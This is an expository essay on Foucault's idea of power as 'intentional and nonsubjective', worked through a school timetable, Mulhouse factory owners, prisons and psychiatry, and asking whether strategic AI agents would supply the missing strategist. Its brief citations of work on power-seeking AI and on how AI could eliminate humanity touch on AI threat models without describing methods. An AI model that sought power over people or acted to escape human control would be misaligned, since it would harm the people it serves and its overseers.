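# Foucault's "intentional and nonsubjective" power and AI agents that have strategies

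## Foucault's view of power and the arrival of AI agents

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian of ideas who wrote about madness, medicine, prisons and sexuality. From *Discipline and Punish*, his 1975 history of the prison, until his death, he developed an account of power that sociologists and political theorists still use and debate. *The History of Sexuality* (Foucault 1978; French original 1976) describes power relations as "intentional and nonsubjective". Roughly, this means that power relations always involve aims, but often nobody planned the overall result. Many people pursue local ends, and their efforts combine into a coherent pattern.

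An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Some agents plan, anticipate what others will do and coordinate with one another, roughly as people expect a strategist to. Foucault described power as a whole without a strategist behind it, and the spread of AI agents raises the question of whether they bring one back. To answer it, it helps to know what he was arguing against.

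### Power without a king

Foucault rejected a view of power that usually combines three ideas. The first is that power is a thing somebody holds and can gain, share or lose. The second is that it works through law, mainly by forbidding. The third is that it comes from a will at the top, originally the king's and, in later versions, that of the state or a ruling class. Foucault complained that political thought had yet to "cut off the head of the king".

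Since the Middle Ages, Western monarchs had built their rule as a system of law and justified it in legal terms, and their opponents adopted those terms. In the eighteenth century, French critics attacked the monarchy for overstepping the law and wanted a purer legal order. Nineteenth-century radicals called the legal system itself a way of using violence for the benefit of a few. But Foucault thought that even they assumed power ought by its nature to follow some fundamental law. This model of power therefore survived even where kings were overthrown or, as in France, executed.

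Foucault objected that the model no longer fit what it was supposed to describe. He held that from the eighteenth century on, newer methods had spread that took charge of people as living bodies. These methods rely more on technique than on right and more on norms than on laws, and they reach well beyond the state. A theorist who looks only for laws and lawgivers will miss them. Foucault accepted that states, laws and dominant groups exist, but he treated them as forms that countless smaller relations of force had settled into, and he warned against starting the analysis from them. On his account, nobody owns power; people exercise it from innumerable points, in unequal and shifting relations. For him, "power" in the singular is only a name for a complicated strategic situation in a particular society.

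Foucault credited Machiavelli with understanding the Prince's power in terms of relations of force, then proposed to go one step further and do without the Prince. AI agents bear on this step because the Prince is about as pure a strategist as political theory offers.

### A school timetable

A handful of terms carry the rest of the argument, and an ordinary (and here imaginary) school timetable is enough to introduce them.

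Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, defined a **power relation** as one in which some people act upon the actions of others, including actions they have not yet taken. A school timetable, for example, fixes where each class meets, when the canteen opens and what counts as late, without physically forcing a pupil to attend. She can still turn up, turn up late, stay away or forge a note. Foucault insisted that power in this sense exists only over people who can act otherwise; a man in chains is in a relation of physical constraint instead.

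Everyone who shapes a school timetable has reasons. The deputy head puts mathematics first thing in the morning because the teachers think pupils concentrate better then. The sports department wants double periods so that changing clothes takes up less of the lesson. Two part-time teachers have asked for free Fridays, and the bus company needs everyone out by half past three. Each of these decisions and requests is a **tactic**, a local move with an aim that the person making it can usually state, often without embarrassment.

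When thousands of schools repeat such moves, children learn to divide the day into equal units, to change task at a bell whether or not they have finished, and to regard lateness as a fault. Parents get most of a working day free, and employers later recruit people who already keep time. The bus company and the sports department certainly didn't design all this to produce punctual workers, though a historian could describe it as if somebody had. A few school reformers may well have wanted that result, but Foucault's claim requires only that no such person directed all the others. When many linked tactics form a coherent pattern, Foucault calls that pattern a **strategy**. In everyday English a strategy always belongs to somebody, but in Foucault it need not, so "plan" is the safer term for what a single agent intends.

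The timetable would achieve little without bells, corridors, registers, an attendance law, school reports with a line for punctuality, and research on attention spans. Foucault called a mixed set of elements that together answer an urgent need a *dispositif*, which English translators often render as **apparatus**. Here the need might be to keep and teach large numbers of children while adults work. In a 1977 interview, he emphasized the relations between the elements. For example, the same statement may serve at one time as an institution's official programme and at another as cover for a practice that nobody discusses. He gave a similar account of a school in *The Subject and Power*, where he listed the layout of the rooms, the regulations, the questions and answers, the marks of each pupil's "value", the surveillance and the rewards, and treated them as one block in which skills, communication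 and power fit together.

**Subject** is probably the term most likely to mislead. Foucault distinguished two meanings: being subject to someone else's control, and being tied to one's own identity by conscience or self-knowledge. He thought the same form of power was at work in both. If teachers write "persistently late" on a pupil's reports for three years, she has to answer to them for it, and she may well come to think of herself as a late sort of person. In that respect she has become a subject, someone who acts and knows and is also answerable to others. Foucault called the subject, more than power, the general theme of his research. The term matters a good deal when discussing machines that act, because many things act without being subjects in this sense.

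### Scoring and ranking, with nobody at the wheel

Scholars applied Foucault's ideas to software that scores and ranks people well before AI agents arrived. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) called this "algorithmic governmentality", after Foucault's word for the institutions, calculations and tactics that govern a population. They divided it into three steps that overlap in practice. Companies and states store data by default, often before anyone knows what it will be for. Software then searches the data for correlations without a prior hypothesis. Finally, organisations use the resulting profiles to anticipate and act on people's behaviour, for instance in granting credit or pricing insurance, and increasingly by adjusting a person's surroundings so that disobedience becomes unlikely. The purpose gets harder to see at every step.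 In one of their examples, a traveller finds a flight from Brussels to Pisa for 180 euros, compares prices elsewhere for half an hour, and returns to find that it costs 50 euros more, because the airline's site has classified the visitor as a "captive traveller". The fare is still 180 euros from a different computer. People at the airline chose these tactics to raise revenue, but nobody appears to have planned the overall effect, in which every hesitation becomes material for a profile. Rouvroy and Berns wrote that such systems do depend on their designers' intentions, and only seem to operate as far as possible from any intention.

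Later writers applied the idea to AI. McKelvey and Roberge, in *Recursive Power*, treat AI as a means of the "conduct of conduct", where "conduct" means both leading others and behaving oneself. They also describe a loop in which IBM's marketing of its Watson system brought in clients, the clients' data improved the system, and the improvement brought in more sales. They partly disagree with Rouvroy and Berns, and give more room to doctrine, meaning what prominent people such as Elon Musk preach about the future of AI and how this steers investment and regulation. Ana Pop Stefanija and Jo Pierson open *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* with a song lyric about a burning car that has no driver, an image that fits the mood of this literature. Krasmann, in *Agency*, grants machines a kind of agency, since they predict, judge and shape how people think,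 but denies that either machines or humans are autonomous subjects. Even Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, who call language models a new apparatus of power and knowledge, reserve the word "agent" for the human user who learns to question the output. Most of these writers treat the machine like the bell and the register, as something whose effects on people they could analyse without asking what it was trying to do.

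### What changes with agents

With an AI agent that question is hard to avoid, because people describe and predict agents by their goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith wrote of "agentic planners", systems that can be treated as using models of the world to choose and carry out plans that promote their objectives. Carlsmith's definition allows any internal workings, as long as this description is close enough to support the same predictions. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. The agents that matter for Foucault's claim are a narrower group that can also use tools to take actions, such as sending a message, running a program or approving a form. Such an agent may still lack the skills of a strategist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates skill at technical problems from strategic competence, which includes anticipating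 how others will respond and revising the plan when the first attempt fails.

By late 2026 agents were doing work that used to require an official. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal from November, describes agents that perform acts to which legal obligations attach, too quickly and in too great a volume for an accountable official to review each one. For a government department, it proposes registering each agent, anchoring it to the department, recording which officer holds the statutory power and how much of it the agent may use, and referring the case to a human whenever the statute reserves the act to that officer. This may be a sensible way to settle who is liable, but it relies on the model Foucault attacked, in which power is a right that somebody holds and hands down. A chart of delegated powers does not determine how power in the department actually works.

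Foucault allowed for planners throughout the network of power, but not for a planner of the whole. If AI agents can represent goals, anticipate others and coordinate in large numbers, do they fill that role, and what happens to his analysis if they do? There are three possible answers.

One answer is that **the analysis fails** when AI agents have strategies. On this view, Foucault could describe strategies without a strategist because anyone looking for one would have found only scattered people with local reasons. An agent with a goal and a plan is a strategist, so its strategy is no longer nonsubjective. Anyone who defends this answer has to show that the agent's plan explains the overall pattern of power. If the plan explains only part of the pattern, it is a tactic, and Foucault's analysis already allows for tactics.

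**Foucault's analysis stands, with new participants.** AI agents then join officials, parents and firms as points from which power acts, and their plans feed into patterns that none of them devised. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) reaches a similar view, even though it starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out their will despite resistance. Foucault wanted to remove that kind of will from the centre of the analysis. The paper concludes that agents leave the old gap between formal authority and real control in place, but move the most important part of it to whoever designs and configures them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) likewise compares autonomous AI with governmentality, as a power that can bypass the sovereign state. However, Foucault reserved "power" for relations between people and classed what tools can do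 as "capacity", so it is unclear whether a machine can be a participant at all. Ayala, in *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, replies that excluding the non-human from power relations is itself an operation of power.

**Foucault's analysis holds only under conditions that AI may remove.** He made the same kind of argument when he called the legal monarchy a form characteristic of Western societies, "yet transitory", and his own account may also apply only to a particular period. One possible condition, which he never stated, is practical. Strategies may have lacked an author partly because no person or office could follow and adjust enough tactics at once, and a large body of coordinated agents perhaps could. The other possible condition, which he did state, is that the people subject to power must be able to act otherwise. Foucault wrote that where the determining factors "saturate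 the whole", no relationship of power remains. In 2013, Rouvroy and Berns worried about adjusted surroundings that already tended toward such saturation, and their account involved no strategist. This second condition could therefore fail even if no AI agent ever qualified as a strategist.

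## What "intentional and nonsubjective" means

All three answers depend on what exactly Foucault claimed in 1976, and most of that claim sits in one paragraph of *The History of Sexuality*. Foucault placed it in the chapter on method, as the fourth of five propositions about power. Besides denying that anyone owns power, he holds in the others that power relations sit inside economic, sexual and other relations, that power comes from below, and that it always meets resistance. He states all five briskly and barely argues for them. The paragraph on intention alone contains six claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

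- People never exercise power without aims.
- It does not follow that the power results from an individual subject's decision.
- No headquarters directs the whole network.
- Tactics are often quite explicit at the level where people use them.
- Tactics connect with one another, spread, and end up forming comprehensive systems.
- These systems have a clear logic and aims that one can decipher, yet often nobody invented them and few people formulated them.

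### Aims without an author

Foucault starts from the fact that historians can make sense of power relations. He thought they could do so because calculation runs all through these relations, whereas a Marxist of the 1970s might have said it was because something else, the economy, explains them. For example, someone trying to understand a double period of sport can begin by asking the sports department what it is for. "Intentional" therefore has roughly its everyday meaning, "directed at an aim", although Foucault writes of "a series of aims and objectives" and does not suppose that each relation has just one.

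Foucault next writes that the presence of aims "does not mean" that the power results from a subject's decision. This rules out inferring such a decision from the aims alone, but it leaves open that some power relations do result from one. For example, finding aims everywhere in a school system does not show that they all go back to one person, although they might.

*Bodies and power, revisited* emphasizes that a strategy, for Foucault, is an operation of power that no subject possesses. Lacking an owner is different from lacking an author. Suppose a historian found that a minister had designed the punctual workforce in every detail. "Nonsubjective" would then be wrong about authorship, but it could still be right about possession, because the minister could not store up, or hand to a successor, whatever makes a class in a distant town sit down when the teacher comes in.

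Foucault denies that any headquarters directs "the entire network" of power, whether it is the governing caste, the groups that control the state, or the people who make the most important economic decisions. A ministry can still direct its own offices, and an employer can still direct a factory. A few pages later he gives another reason to doubt that anyone directs the whole network, because there may be no single strategy behind it. He rejects the idea of one long campaign to confine sex to married couples who want children, because it doesn't account for how much the aims and methods varied by sex, age and class. Instead he describes four great strategies that took shape from the eighteenth century on, including the medical treatment of women's bodies and the supervision of children's sexual habits.

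Foucault calls the openness of tactics "the local cynicism of power". He seems to mean something closer to shamelessness than to deceit, since he adds that the people behind the tactics are often free of hypocrisy. He describes tactics as talkative and strategies as almost unspoken. A historian can therefore read minutes, regulations and handbooks fairly literally, without looking for a secret motive behind each one. The documents probably lack only the pattern that the tactics form together. Foucault later told two American commentators that people know what they do, and frequently why they do it, but not what effects it has.

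### "Often" and "few"

In Robert Hurley's translation, Foucault writes that "it is often the case that no one is there to have invented them", which leaves room for exceptions. Colin Gordon translated the same sentence for Foucault's *Power/Knowledge* (1980), a collection of interviews and other writings, as "it turns out that no one can have conceived and very few formulated them". Gordon's version has no "often", and its "can" makes the absence of an author sound necessary. Readers of the two translations could therefore reasonably disagree about what Foucault taught.

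Foucault's own concessions favour the weaker version. In the 1977 interview in which he explained the apparatus, one of the interviewers, Grosrichard, pointed out an inconsistency. Foucault usually described power as building up from small places, but in the book he had also written of power reaching down from a centre into the faintest forms of desire. Foucault said he had inwardly blushed to hear this, and then defended the passage as a special case. Until the middle of the sixteenth century, he explained, the Catholic Church had supervised sexuality from some distance, mainly through a yearly confession. Around the time of the Council of Trent, it developed much finer techniques of self-examination and spiritual direction to train its clergy in seminaries and monasteries. It then tried to extend these techniques to society as a whole, and Foucault agreed that this move went "from the top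 downwards". So he knew that an institution had deliberately spread at least one large strategy from a centre, and he did not think this refuted his account.

Foucault's phrase "few who can be said to have formulated them" allows that some people put a strategy into words. They can do that long after it has begun to work, whereas inventing a strategy means thinking it up, so that it exists because of its inventor. Suppose a Victorian school reformer published a pamphlet praising bells and registers because they turn out punctual workers. The reformer would be one of the few who formulated the strategy. The pamphlet would count against Foucault's claim only if it came before the practice and the people who drew up timetables had followed it. A document that states the whole strategy is therefore not enough to show that the strategy had an author.

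Foucault also explained why strategies so often look authored. On the page where he proposes (with a "perhaps") doing without the Prince, he remarks that a great strategy can look in retrospect like a "unitary and voluntarist" policy, meaning a single policy that somebody willed. A historian who already knows the outcome can pick out a hundred tactics that led to it, and someone then seems to have directed them all. Foucault wanted to replace the Prince with a strategy "immanent in force relationships", which exists in the relations between people and not in a separate plan above them.

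### Who spoke of a strategy without a strategist

People now sum up Foucault's paragraph with two slogans that don't appear in it. One comes from the psychoanalyst Catherine Millot, who took part in the same 1977 interview. She read out the sentence about anonymous strategies, told Foucault he was defining "something like a strategy without a subject", and asked how anyone could conceive of that.

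Foucault answered with the example of early nineteenth-century employers in Mulhouse and northern France, who took various measures to keep workers at their factories. He said these measures resulted in a coherent and rational strategy, but that it is "no longer possible to identify a person who conceived it". Strictly, this is a claim about what anyone can still find out. A little later he said that the strategy had developed without any need to attribute it to a subject who lays down the law, which is a claim about what is needed to explain it. He did not say in either remark that the strategy could not have had an author.

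Jacques-Alain Miller, another interviewer, suggested as a compromise that there is no subject but there is "an effect of finalisation", so that the whole seems to head towards an end. Foucault accepted the phrase and added that the effect is relative to an objective, in this case mastering a drifting labour force. When Miller then called the objective "imposed", Foucault changed this to "turns out to be imposed".

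Millot also asked what role this left for social classes, and Foucault admitted that his account was obscure on this point. He accepted that the strategy of making workers moral belonged to the bourgeoisie, and even that it allowed the bourgeoisie to be the class it was. But he would not say that the bourgeoisie, like one big person with a project, had invented the strategy and forced it on the workers. On this view, a strategy can belong to people who did not devise it and who became a group partly by taking part in it. "Nonsubjective" thus rules out both a lone schemer and a class that acts like one.

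The better-known version, "a strategy without a strategist", appears in the 1982 book for which Foucault wrote *The Subject and Power* as an afterword. The wording is the commentators'. They used it when they asked how one could talk of such a thing at all, and they answered that one has to look in the practices themselves. The two phrases differ in meaning, though many readers treat them as interchangeable. A machine might represent a goal, anticipate what others will do and adjust a plan without being answerable to anyone, as a subject is. It would then be a strategist but not a subject, which would contradict the commentators' phrase but not Millot's.

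### By-product or unstated norm

The simplest reading of "intentional and nonsubjective" applies each adjective to a different level. People intend their tactics, but nobody need intend the strategy that results when those tactics combine. Scholars often cite Heller (1996), in *Power, Subjectification, and Resistance in Foucault*, for a version of this reading. It removes the apparent paradox of an intention that nobody has, and it fits Foucault's contrast between tactics, which people talk about freely, and strategies, which go almost unspoken.

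It does so by separating two terms that Foucault applied together to power relations, "intentional" and "nonsubjective." He also wrote that the comprehensive systems themselves have aims one can decipher. If a strategy is only a by-product of many people's intentional acts, as a traffic jam is, it is hard to see why it should have aims.

Foucault's "rule of double conditioning", which comes a few pages after the paragraph on intention, raises a second difficulty. Foucault denies that tactics and strategies form two separate levels, one microscopic and one macroscopic, or that either is a scaled copy of the other. He argues that a strategy depends on precise local relations, and that local relations cannot keep working unless they eventually become part of an overall strategy. In his example of the family, the father is not the king's representative at home, nor is the state an enlarged father.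 But because the family was a rather closed unit, unlike the other mechanisms of power, it could support campaigns both to limit and to encourage births, as well as the growing medical interest in sex.

The school timetable has the same two-way dependence. The sports department's request for a double period helps maintain a day divided into equal units, but nobody could ask for one unless schools already divided the day into periods. The strategy shapes which tactics are possible, and even which ones people can think of. A defender of the two-level reading can accept this by treating the levels as two scales of description, and Foucault himself speaks of a "restricted level". But the defender has to give up the idea that tactics come first and the strategy merely results from them.

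Tiisala (2024), in *Power and Freedom in the Space of Reasons*, starts from the practices instead, drawing on a problem about rules that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. To follow a stated rule, a person has to know how to apply it. If that knowledge always took the form of another stated rule, the person would need a third rule for applying the second, and so on without end. At some point, people must simply have learned to act correctly through training and habit. Their practice then has norms, since they can get things right or wrong, even if they have never put those norms into words.

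Tiisala thinks Foucault's great anonymous strategies are implicit in what people do in much the same way. They give the field of action a definite direction, have no single author, and shape what people can do without those people fully understanding it. At the school, a teacher might mark a pupil late at two minutes past nine without recording that the bus caused it. The teacher is applying a norm about who must account for lost time, and could apply it for thirty years without stating it. For Tiisala, "intentional but non-subjective" describes these strategies, while the relations between individuals that make up the strategies are intentional in the ordinary way. Tiisala draws on a late remark of Foucault's to add a third level, states of domination, where strategies have become exceptionally rigid.

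On this reading, a strategy can have aims of its own, because a practice can be directed toward an end that none of its participants has stated. This also helps explain why Foucault says there are "few who can be said to have formulated them". Tiisala's example is France in the 1970s, where some people fought for better prison conditions and others resisted homophobia. Neither group needed to know that both were opposing the same way of governing, which used the human sciences to make individuals normal.

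Still, an unstated norm is not quite an aim. The teacher's habit contains a standard for judging pupils, but getting from that standard to a goal such as a punctual workforce takes a further argument. Tiisala also holds that merely making a strategy visible makes it harder to sustain, because people can then assess and revise it. That may be true of norms that work by seeming obvious, but it fits the Mulhouse case less well. By Foucault's own account, societies that consciously promoted programmes for moralising the workers helped the early experiments to spread, so stating the aim openly seems to have helped.

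The by-product reading better explains how a pattern could arise with no inventor, while Tiisala's better explains how it could persist with hardly anyone to describe it. The same pattern could easily begin in the first way and continue in the second.

### Advice, generalisation or definition

Under either reading, it is unclear how strong a claim Foucault was making. He may have been giving researchers a rule of method, reporting what tends to happen in certain societies, or making a general claim about what power is. His texts partly support each possibility, and different evidence would count against each.

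Read as a rule of method, the claim means that anyone who studies power should begin with local tactics and follow how they link up, instead of asking first who is in charge. "Let us not look for the headquarters" supports this reading, because it is an instruction. Foucault introduced double conditioning and its three companion rules as "cautionary prescriptions" and said he did not intend them as methodological imperatives. In the 1977 interview he said he wanted an "analytic" of power, not a theory. He argued that a theory has to treat power as emerging at a definite place and time and then reconstruct how it emerged, as Rousseau did when he imagined people who start out equal and later lose their rights. An analytic needs only a grid for examining relations. In *The Subject and Power* he added that a theory takes its object as given in advance and so cannot be the basis of the analysis.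 But he opened that essay by warning that its ideas were "neither a theory nor a methodology", so he might also have rejected the label "rule of method".

Finding one strategy that someone authored would not refute the advice to begin with tactics rather than planners. The advice would fail if it made people worse at their work, for instance if historians who began with the planners regularly explained more. It also carries a risk, because a researcher who never looks for a headquarters cannot cite the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

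Read as a historical generalisation, the claim is that large strategies of power in modern Western societies often have no author. The word "often" fits this reading. So does the end of the chapter on method, where Foucault says he chose the strategic model because relations of force that had long found expression in war had gradually moved into the political order in Western societies, rather than out of theoretical preference. To test the generalisation, historians would have to examine many large strategies and look for people who had the overall pattern in mind beforehand and adjusted the local moves to fit it. If most strategies had such people, as the Church's did after Trent, Foucault would be wrong. He gave examples but no count, so "often" rests on his impression of the archives he knew. The generalisation could also stop holding in a later period, even if it was true of the one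 he described.

The third possibility is that power is nonsubjective by nature. Foucault's proposition sounds this way because he states it in the present tense and without restriction. He also told his interviewers that power in the substantive sense "doesn't exist", which suggests that there is nothing a single author could have made. But he hedges where a definition would need to be firm. He writes that one should not look for power's "condition of possibility" in a central point, but immediately adds "or in any case the viewpoint" from which one can understand its exercise. The addition shifts the claim from power itself to the viewpoint of the person studying it.

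Foucault's later work also makes a definition unlikely. According to *Foucault and the strategic model of power*, he began to re-examine the strategic concept in his lectures of 1975–76, and from 1978 he described power alternatively as government, or as action upon the actions of others. One person can act upon another's actions with or without a plan for the whole society, so the later definition doesn't settle the question of authorship.

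If Foucault's claim is that nobody ever directs a large strategy, his own concession about Trent refutes it, because one counterexample is enough. Two narrower claims survive. The first is that people always exercise power with aims, which he does not qualify with "often". The second is that no strategy works without support from below, whether or not it has an author. Just after the exchange about Trent, Foucault insisted that any movement from above needs a "capillarity" from below at the same time, and he gave feudalism as his example. The lord who collected rent from his serfs dealt with them almost face to face. He needed the backing of the feudal order, but the power of the French kings in turn depended on countless local relations like this one, which were not small copies of royal power. To refute this second claim, somebody would have to show a plan that took effect across a society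 without relying on any existing relations between people.

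## How a strategy can form without anyone devising it

When Catherine Millot asked how there could be a strategy without a subject, Foucault answered with historical examples instead of a definition. He described how French employers tied workers to their factories, and how psychiatrists and magistrates came to need each other. Earlier in the interview, he had used the prison as an example of an institution with a by-product that nobody wanted but other people later exploited.

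Foucault also outlined roughly how an apparatus forms in general. It starts when one strategic objective becomes dominant at a particular moment. For example, a large drifting population was a burden to a trading economy, and the need to absorb these people gave rise to an apparatus that gradually took charge of madness and mental illness. From then on, every effect of the apparatus, wanted or not, strengthens some effects and interferes with others, so somebody has to readjust the parts. People also keep finding new strategic uses for what already exists. The outline leaves out who does the readjusting, and the three cases are convincing roughly to the extent that they identify who does it.

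### Keeping workers in Mulhouse

Mulhouse, in Alsace, was one of the places where large-scale French industry began, and its employers had trouble keeping their workers. A factory full of expensive machines loses money when trained workers leave. From around 1825 to 1830, employers there and in northern France tried various remedies. Foucault only lists them, but it's easy to see how each one could keep a worker from leaving.

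Employers pressed their workers to marry, which made it harder for them to leave for another town. They provided housing and built workers' estates, so anyone who left the job might lose their home as well. They demanded rent in advance but paid wages only at the end of the month, which kept households in debt (Foucault mentions that Marx had already described this as a kind of slavery through credit). Savings banks gave workers something to lose. Under the truck system, workers depended for their goods on grocers and wine merchants who acted for the bosses. An employer could easily state the aim of any of these tactics, and that aim would concern his own factory.

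The tactics also supported one another, whether or not anyone had meant them to. A married man needs a house, a household that has just paid its rent in advance needs credit at the shop, and a family in debt to the shop can't easily leave. An employer who began with housing would therefore find the other measures more useful.

Philanthropists then began to describe these practices as ways of making the working class moral, so a marriage or a savings book could count as a sign of good character. This probably did a great deal to spread the tactics, because it gave people who owned no factory a reason to promote them. Societies and institutions openly campaigned for such programmes. Questions about women's work and children's schooling became attached to them, although neither had much to do with labour turnover in a spinning mill.

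By this stage schooling was a matter for Parliament, while workers' housing was still a local initiative. Foucault places employers' unions, chambers of commerce and similar bodies between Parliament and local initiatives, and he credits them with inventing, modifying and readjusting measures to suit the time and place. These bodies largely explain how scattered tactics could become more coherent without a central plan, because they could learn what had worked in one town, recommend it in another and change whatever didn't fit.

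Foucault considered three parties that might have devised the strategy: François Guizot, the minister behind the schools legislation; Dupin, who wrote books on the subject; and the employers' unions. He rejected them all, though each had contributed a part. The strategy succeeded, he said, "because it met the urgent need" to master a floating labour force.

Foucault's "because" needs more support than he gave it, since many urgent needs go unmet. A need can explain a result only through people who feel it and act on it. At Mulhouse, an owner who lost fewer workers after building houses had a reason to build more, and his competitors had a reason to copy him. He could drop a measure that made no difference. Over twenty or thirty years, the surviving measures would tend to be those that kept workers in place, even if no one had ever compared them all.

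Mulhouse is also a less favourable example than Foucault made it sound, because historians know the names of some of the planners there. The town's manufacturers had their own industrial society from 1826, and in 1853 a company led by the mill owner Jean Dollfus began to build the town's best-known workers' estate. But Dollfus didn't plan the combination of estates, school laws, savings banks and moral campaigns across France, and only this larger pattern has no author.

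### The prison and its delinquents

At Mulhouse, people looked for remedies to a problem. The prison shows how a strategy can also develop from a remedy that went wrong.

By the early nineteenth century, detention seemed the most efficient and rational response to crime. Courts sent offenders to the same buildings, where they met, learned from one another and acquired a record that stayed with them after release. Foucault described the prison as filtering and concentrating criminals, turning them into professionals and closing them off from everyone else. This produced a distinct delinquent milieu, whereas in the eighteenth century illegal practices had been spread much more loosely through society. Foucault insisted that no hidden subject of history had planned or wanted this outcome.

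From about the 1830s, other people put this milieu to use. Foucault's example in the interview is organised prostitution, which profited from pleasure with the help of people whom prison had cut off from ordinary work. *Discipline and Punish* adds that the police recruited informers from the same milieu. Foucault called this re-use the "strategic completion" (*remplissement*) of the apparatus. The French word suggests filling something up, and he pictured a new strategy filling a space that an unintended effect had left empty.

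The people who promoted imprisonment did not want to produce delinquents. Prisons produced them anyway, and other people later profited from them. Each group had its own plans, but neither designed the whole arrangement. Still, someone who arrived in 1850 and saw how well prisons, informers and brothels fitted together might reasonably have suspected a single design.

Foucault called the delinquent milieu "entirely unforeseen" as well as unintended. People can foresee an effect without intending it, as a surgeon foresees a scar. Foucault himself reports in *Discipline and Punish* that critics were complaining as early as the 1820s that prisons produced repeat offenders, so "unforeseen" can describe only the first years. After that, officials who kept sending people to prison knew roughly what the result would be, and their reasons for continuing need a separate explanation.

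### Doctors and magistrates

In Foucault's third case, psychiatry and criminal justice each had a problem the other could solve. In the nineteenth century, psychiatrists began to give opinions on crimes, and courts and prisons began to supervise people for being abnormal as well as for breaking the law.

It is odd that psychiatrists wanted to claim criminals as patients, since they had only just separated their work from the old practice of locking up the mad, the poor and the criminal together. Foucault thought that an independent psychiatry needed recognition as part of public hygiene, alongside the doctors who fought epidemics, and that this required a danger as well as a disease. The diagnosis of homicidal mania met that need because it described a madness that showed almost no signs before it led to a monstrous crime. Trained doctors could supposedly detect it in advance when ordinary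 sensible people could not, and this gave doctors a right to intervene.

The magistrates went along somewhat reluctantly. Their penal code punished acts, but the prison was supposed to reform the individual who had committed them, and a judge can't easily prescribe reform for someone whose motives he doesn't understand. When a crime had no intelligible reason, the courts had to admit someone who claimed he could find one. Foucault saw the same logic when an admirable person said recently that the murderer Patrick Henry couldn't be executed because nobody understood him. Foucault asked whether it would have been all right to kill him if they had understood him.

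The result was a large body of theory and law about "degenerates", which neither profession had needed when it began. Foucault spoke of the doctors' and magistrates' necessities rather than their interests. Gérard Miller, another of the interviewers, thought the change of words gained little. He had a point, although "necessity" fits the magistrates better, since they gave up ground they would have preferred to keep. But a necessity works only through people who notice it, and Foucault conceded something close to this a moment later. When Le Gaufey suggested that he was treating society as an organism that preserves itself, Foucault replied that a relation of force becomes stronger and wider only if somebody manoeuvres. The psychiatrists, for example, had to manoeuvre to gain their place.

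Gérard Miller also complained that these strategies were too neat and left no room for "the shambles". Foucault agreed that the alliance had come out of a mess. He compared himself to someone explaining a battle, who has to ask why a move worked and how a line held. This is a fair defence, but a historian who starts from the tactics that worked will notice fewer of those that failed.

### An effect of finalisation

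The Mulhouse case suggests two possible sources for the "effect of finalisation", the apparent aim of the whole. Each employer wanted to keep his own workers, so the aim already existed on a small scale. People also watched the results and adjusted their measures, and most of the adjustments pushed in the same direction.

This partly resolves the difficulty with treating a strategy as a by-product. Drivers in a traffic jam don't try to preserve it, and they leave if they can. At Mulhouse, by contrast, people who saw workers leaving kept trying other things until the workers stayed. When many people keep correcting a pattern in one direction, it will look purposeful, and it is purposeful in a limited sense.

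The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* goes further and describes strategies as embodying intentions of their own, above those of the individuals engaged in them. None of the three cases requires such intentions. Everything that happened at Mulhouse can be explained by the aims of people responding to one another, including the aims they acquired along the way.

For a strategy to form this way, people need channels through which they can learn of one another's tactics. Grosrichard remarked that all the examples came from the nineteenth century, when society and the state were already highly centralised. Foucault replied that this period also had parliaments, publishing, great exhibitions, universities and a wide circulation of information, and that "bourgeois power" could use these to develop its grand strategies. He thought the absolute monarchy had been too rigid for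 that. On this account, better communication makes authorless strategies easier to form.

### Mandeville's bees and the invisible hand

Grosrichard asked whether the model for all this was *The Fable of the Bees*, published in 1714. In it, the physician Bernard Mandeville described a rich and busy hive whose members are vain, greedy and dishonest. When the bees suddenly become virtuous, trade collapses because locksmiths, lawyers and makers of luxuries have no more work. The bees' private vices had produced a public benefit that none of them intended. Foucault replied, "I wouldn't exactly say that", and moved on to the doctors and magistrates without explaining the difference.

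Mandeville's fable is an early relative of what economists, after Adam Smith, call an invisible-hand explanation. Such an explanation shows how a social outcome can arise from many people pursuing their own ends, without a ruler, an agreement or any concern for the common good. In a discussion under Organizations and Markets' *Unintended Consequences and the Social Sciences* (2007), the economist Nicolai Foss recalls the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's condition that the outcome must be the unintended result of several intentional actors interacting. A path trodden by one man and his dog does not qualify, even if the man never meant to make it, because it does not involve several such actors interacting.

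The labour strategy that began at Mulhouse easily meets this condition, but it differs from the textbook cases of a pure invisible-hand explanation, in which nobody's aim matches the outcome. A baker who wants to earn a living helps to feed a city at a low price, but nothing in that aim resembles a well-fed city. An employer who wants to keep his spinners already has a small version of the final result in mind, and some of the societies that joined later had nearly the whole of it in mind, at least for the working class they hoped to improve. In Foucault's case, several people's aims match parts of the outcome, but nobody designed the combination.

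Foucault's story also includes law and organisation, which the simplest invisible-hand models leave out. Parliament passed measures on schooling, employers formed unions, and chambers of commerce changed existing arrangements. Both sides are supposed to gain from a market exchange, but in Foucault's story some parties did not. A family that paid rent in advance out of wages it hadn't yet received, for example, was trapped.

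The doctors and magistrates are closer to Mandeville than the Mulhouse employers are, which makes them a slightly odd example for setting him apart. The two professions wanted different things, and neither set out to build a theory of degeneracy. Still, they were organised bodies that bargained over the boundary between them. Mandeville's hive also needed someone in charge, since he wrote that private vices could become public benefits through the skilful management of a politician.

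Foucault returned to the invisible hand in later lectures at the Collège de France, where he stressed the economy's invisibility in Smith's account. *What's Not to See* disputes this reading and his view that Smith's economic agents are egoists. It suggests a better match in Adam Ferguson, Smith's Scottish contemporary, who traced social change to unintended, contingent and conflict-ridden beginnings. The comparison with the market tends to leave out conflict, although Foucault's cases are full of it.

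### Taylor's demand for purposes

The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to the idea of purposefulness without a purpose in *Foucault on freedom and truth* (Taylor, 2012), an essay first published in 1984. He accepted that social patterns can arise without anyone planning them, and he counted invisible-hand explanations among the respectable ways of accounting for this. But he argued that we must make such a pattern intelligible through what people purposely do. Otherwise the word "strategy" only labels a coincidence or suggests a mysterious will behind events. He thought Foucault had not met this requirement.

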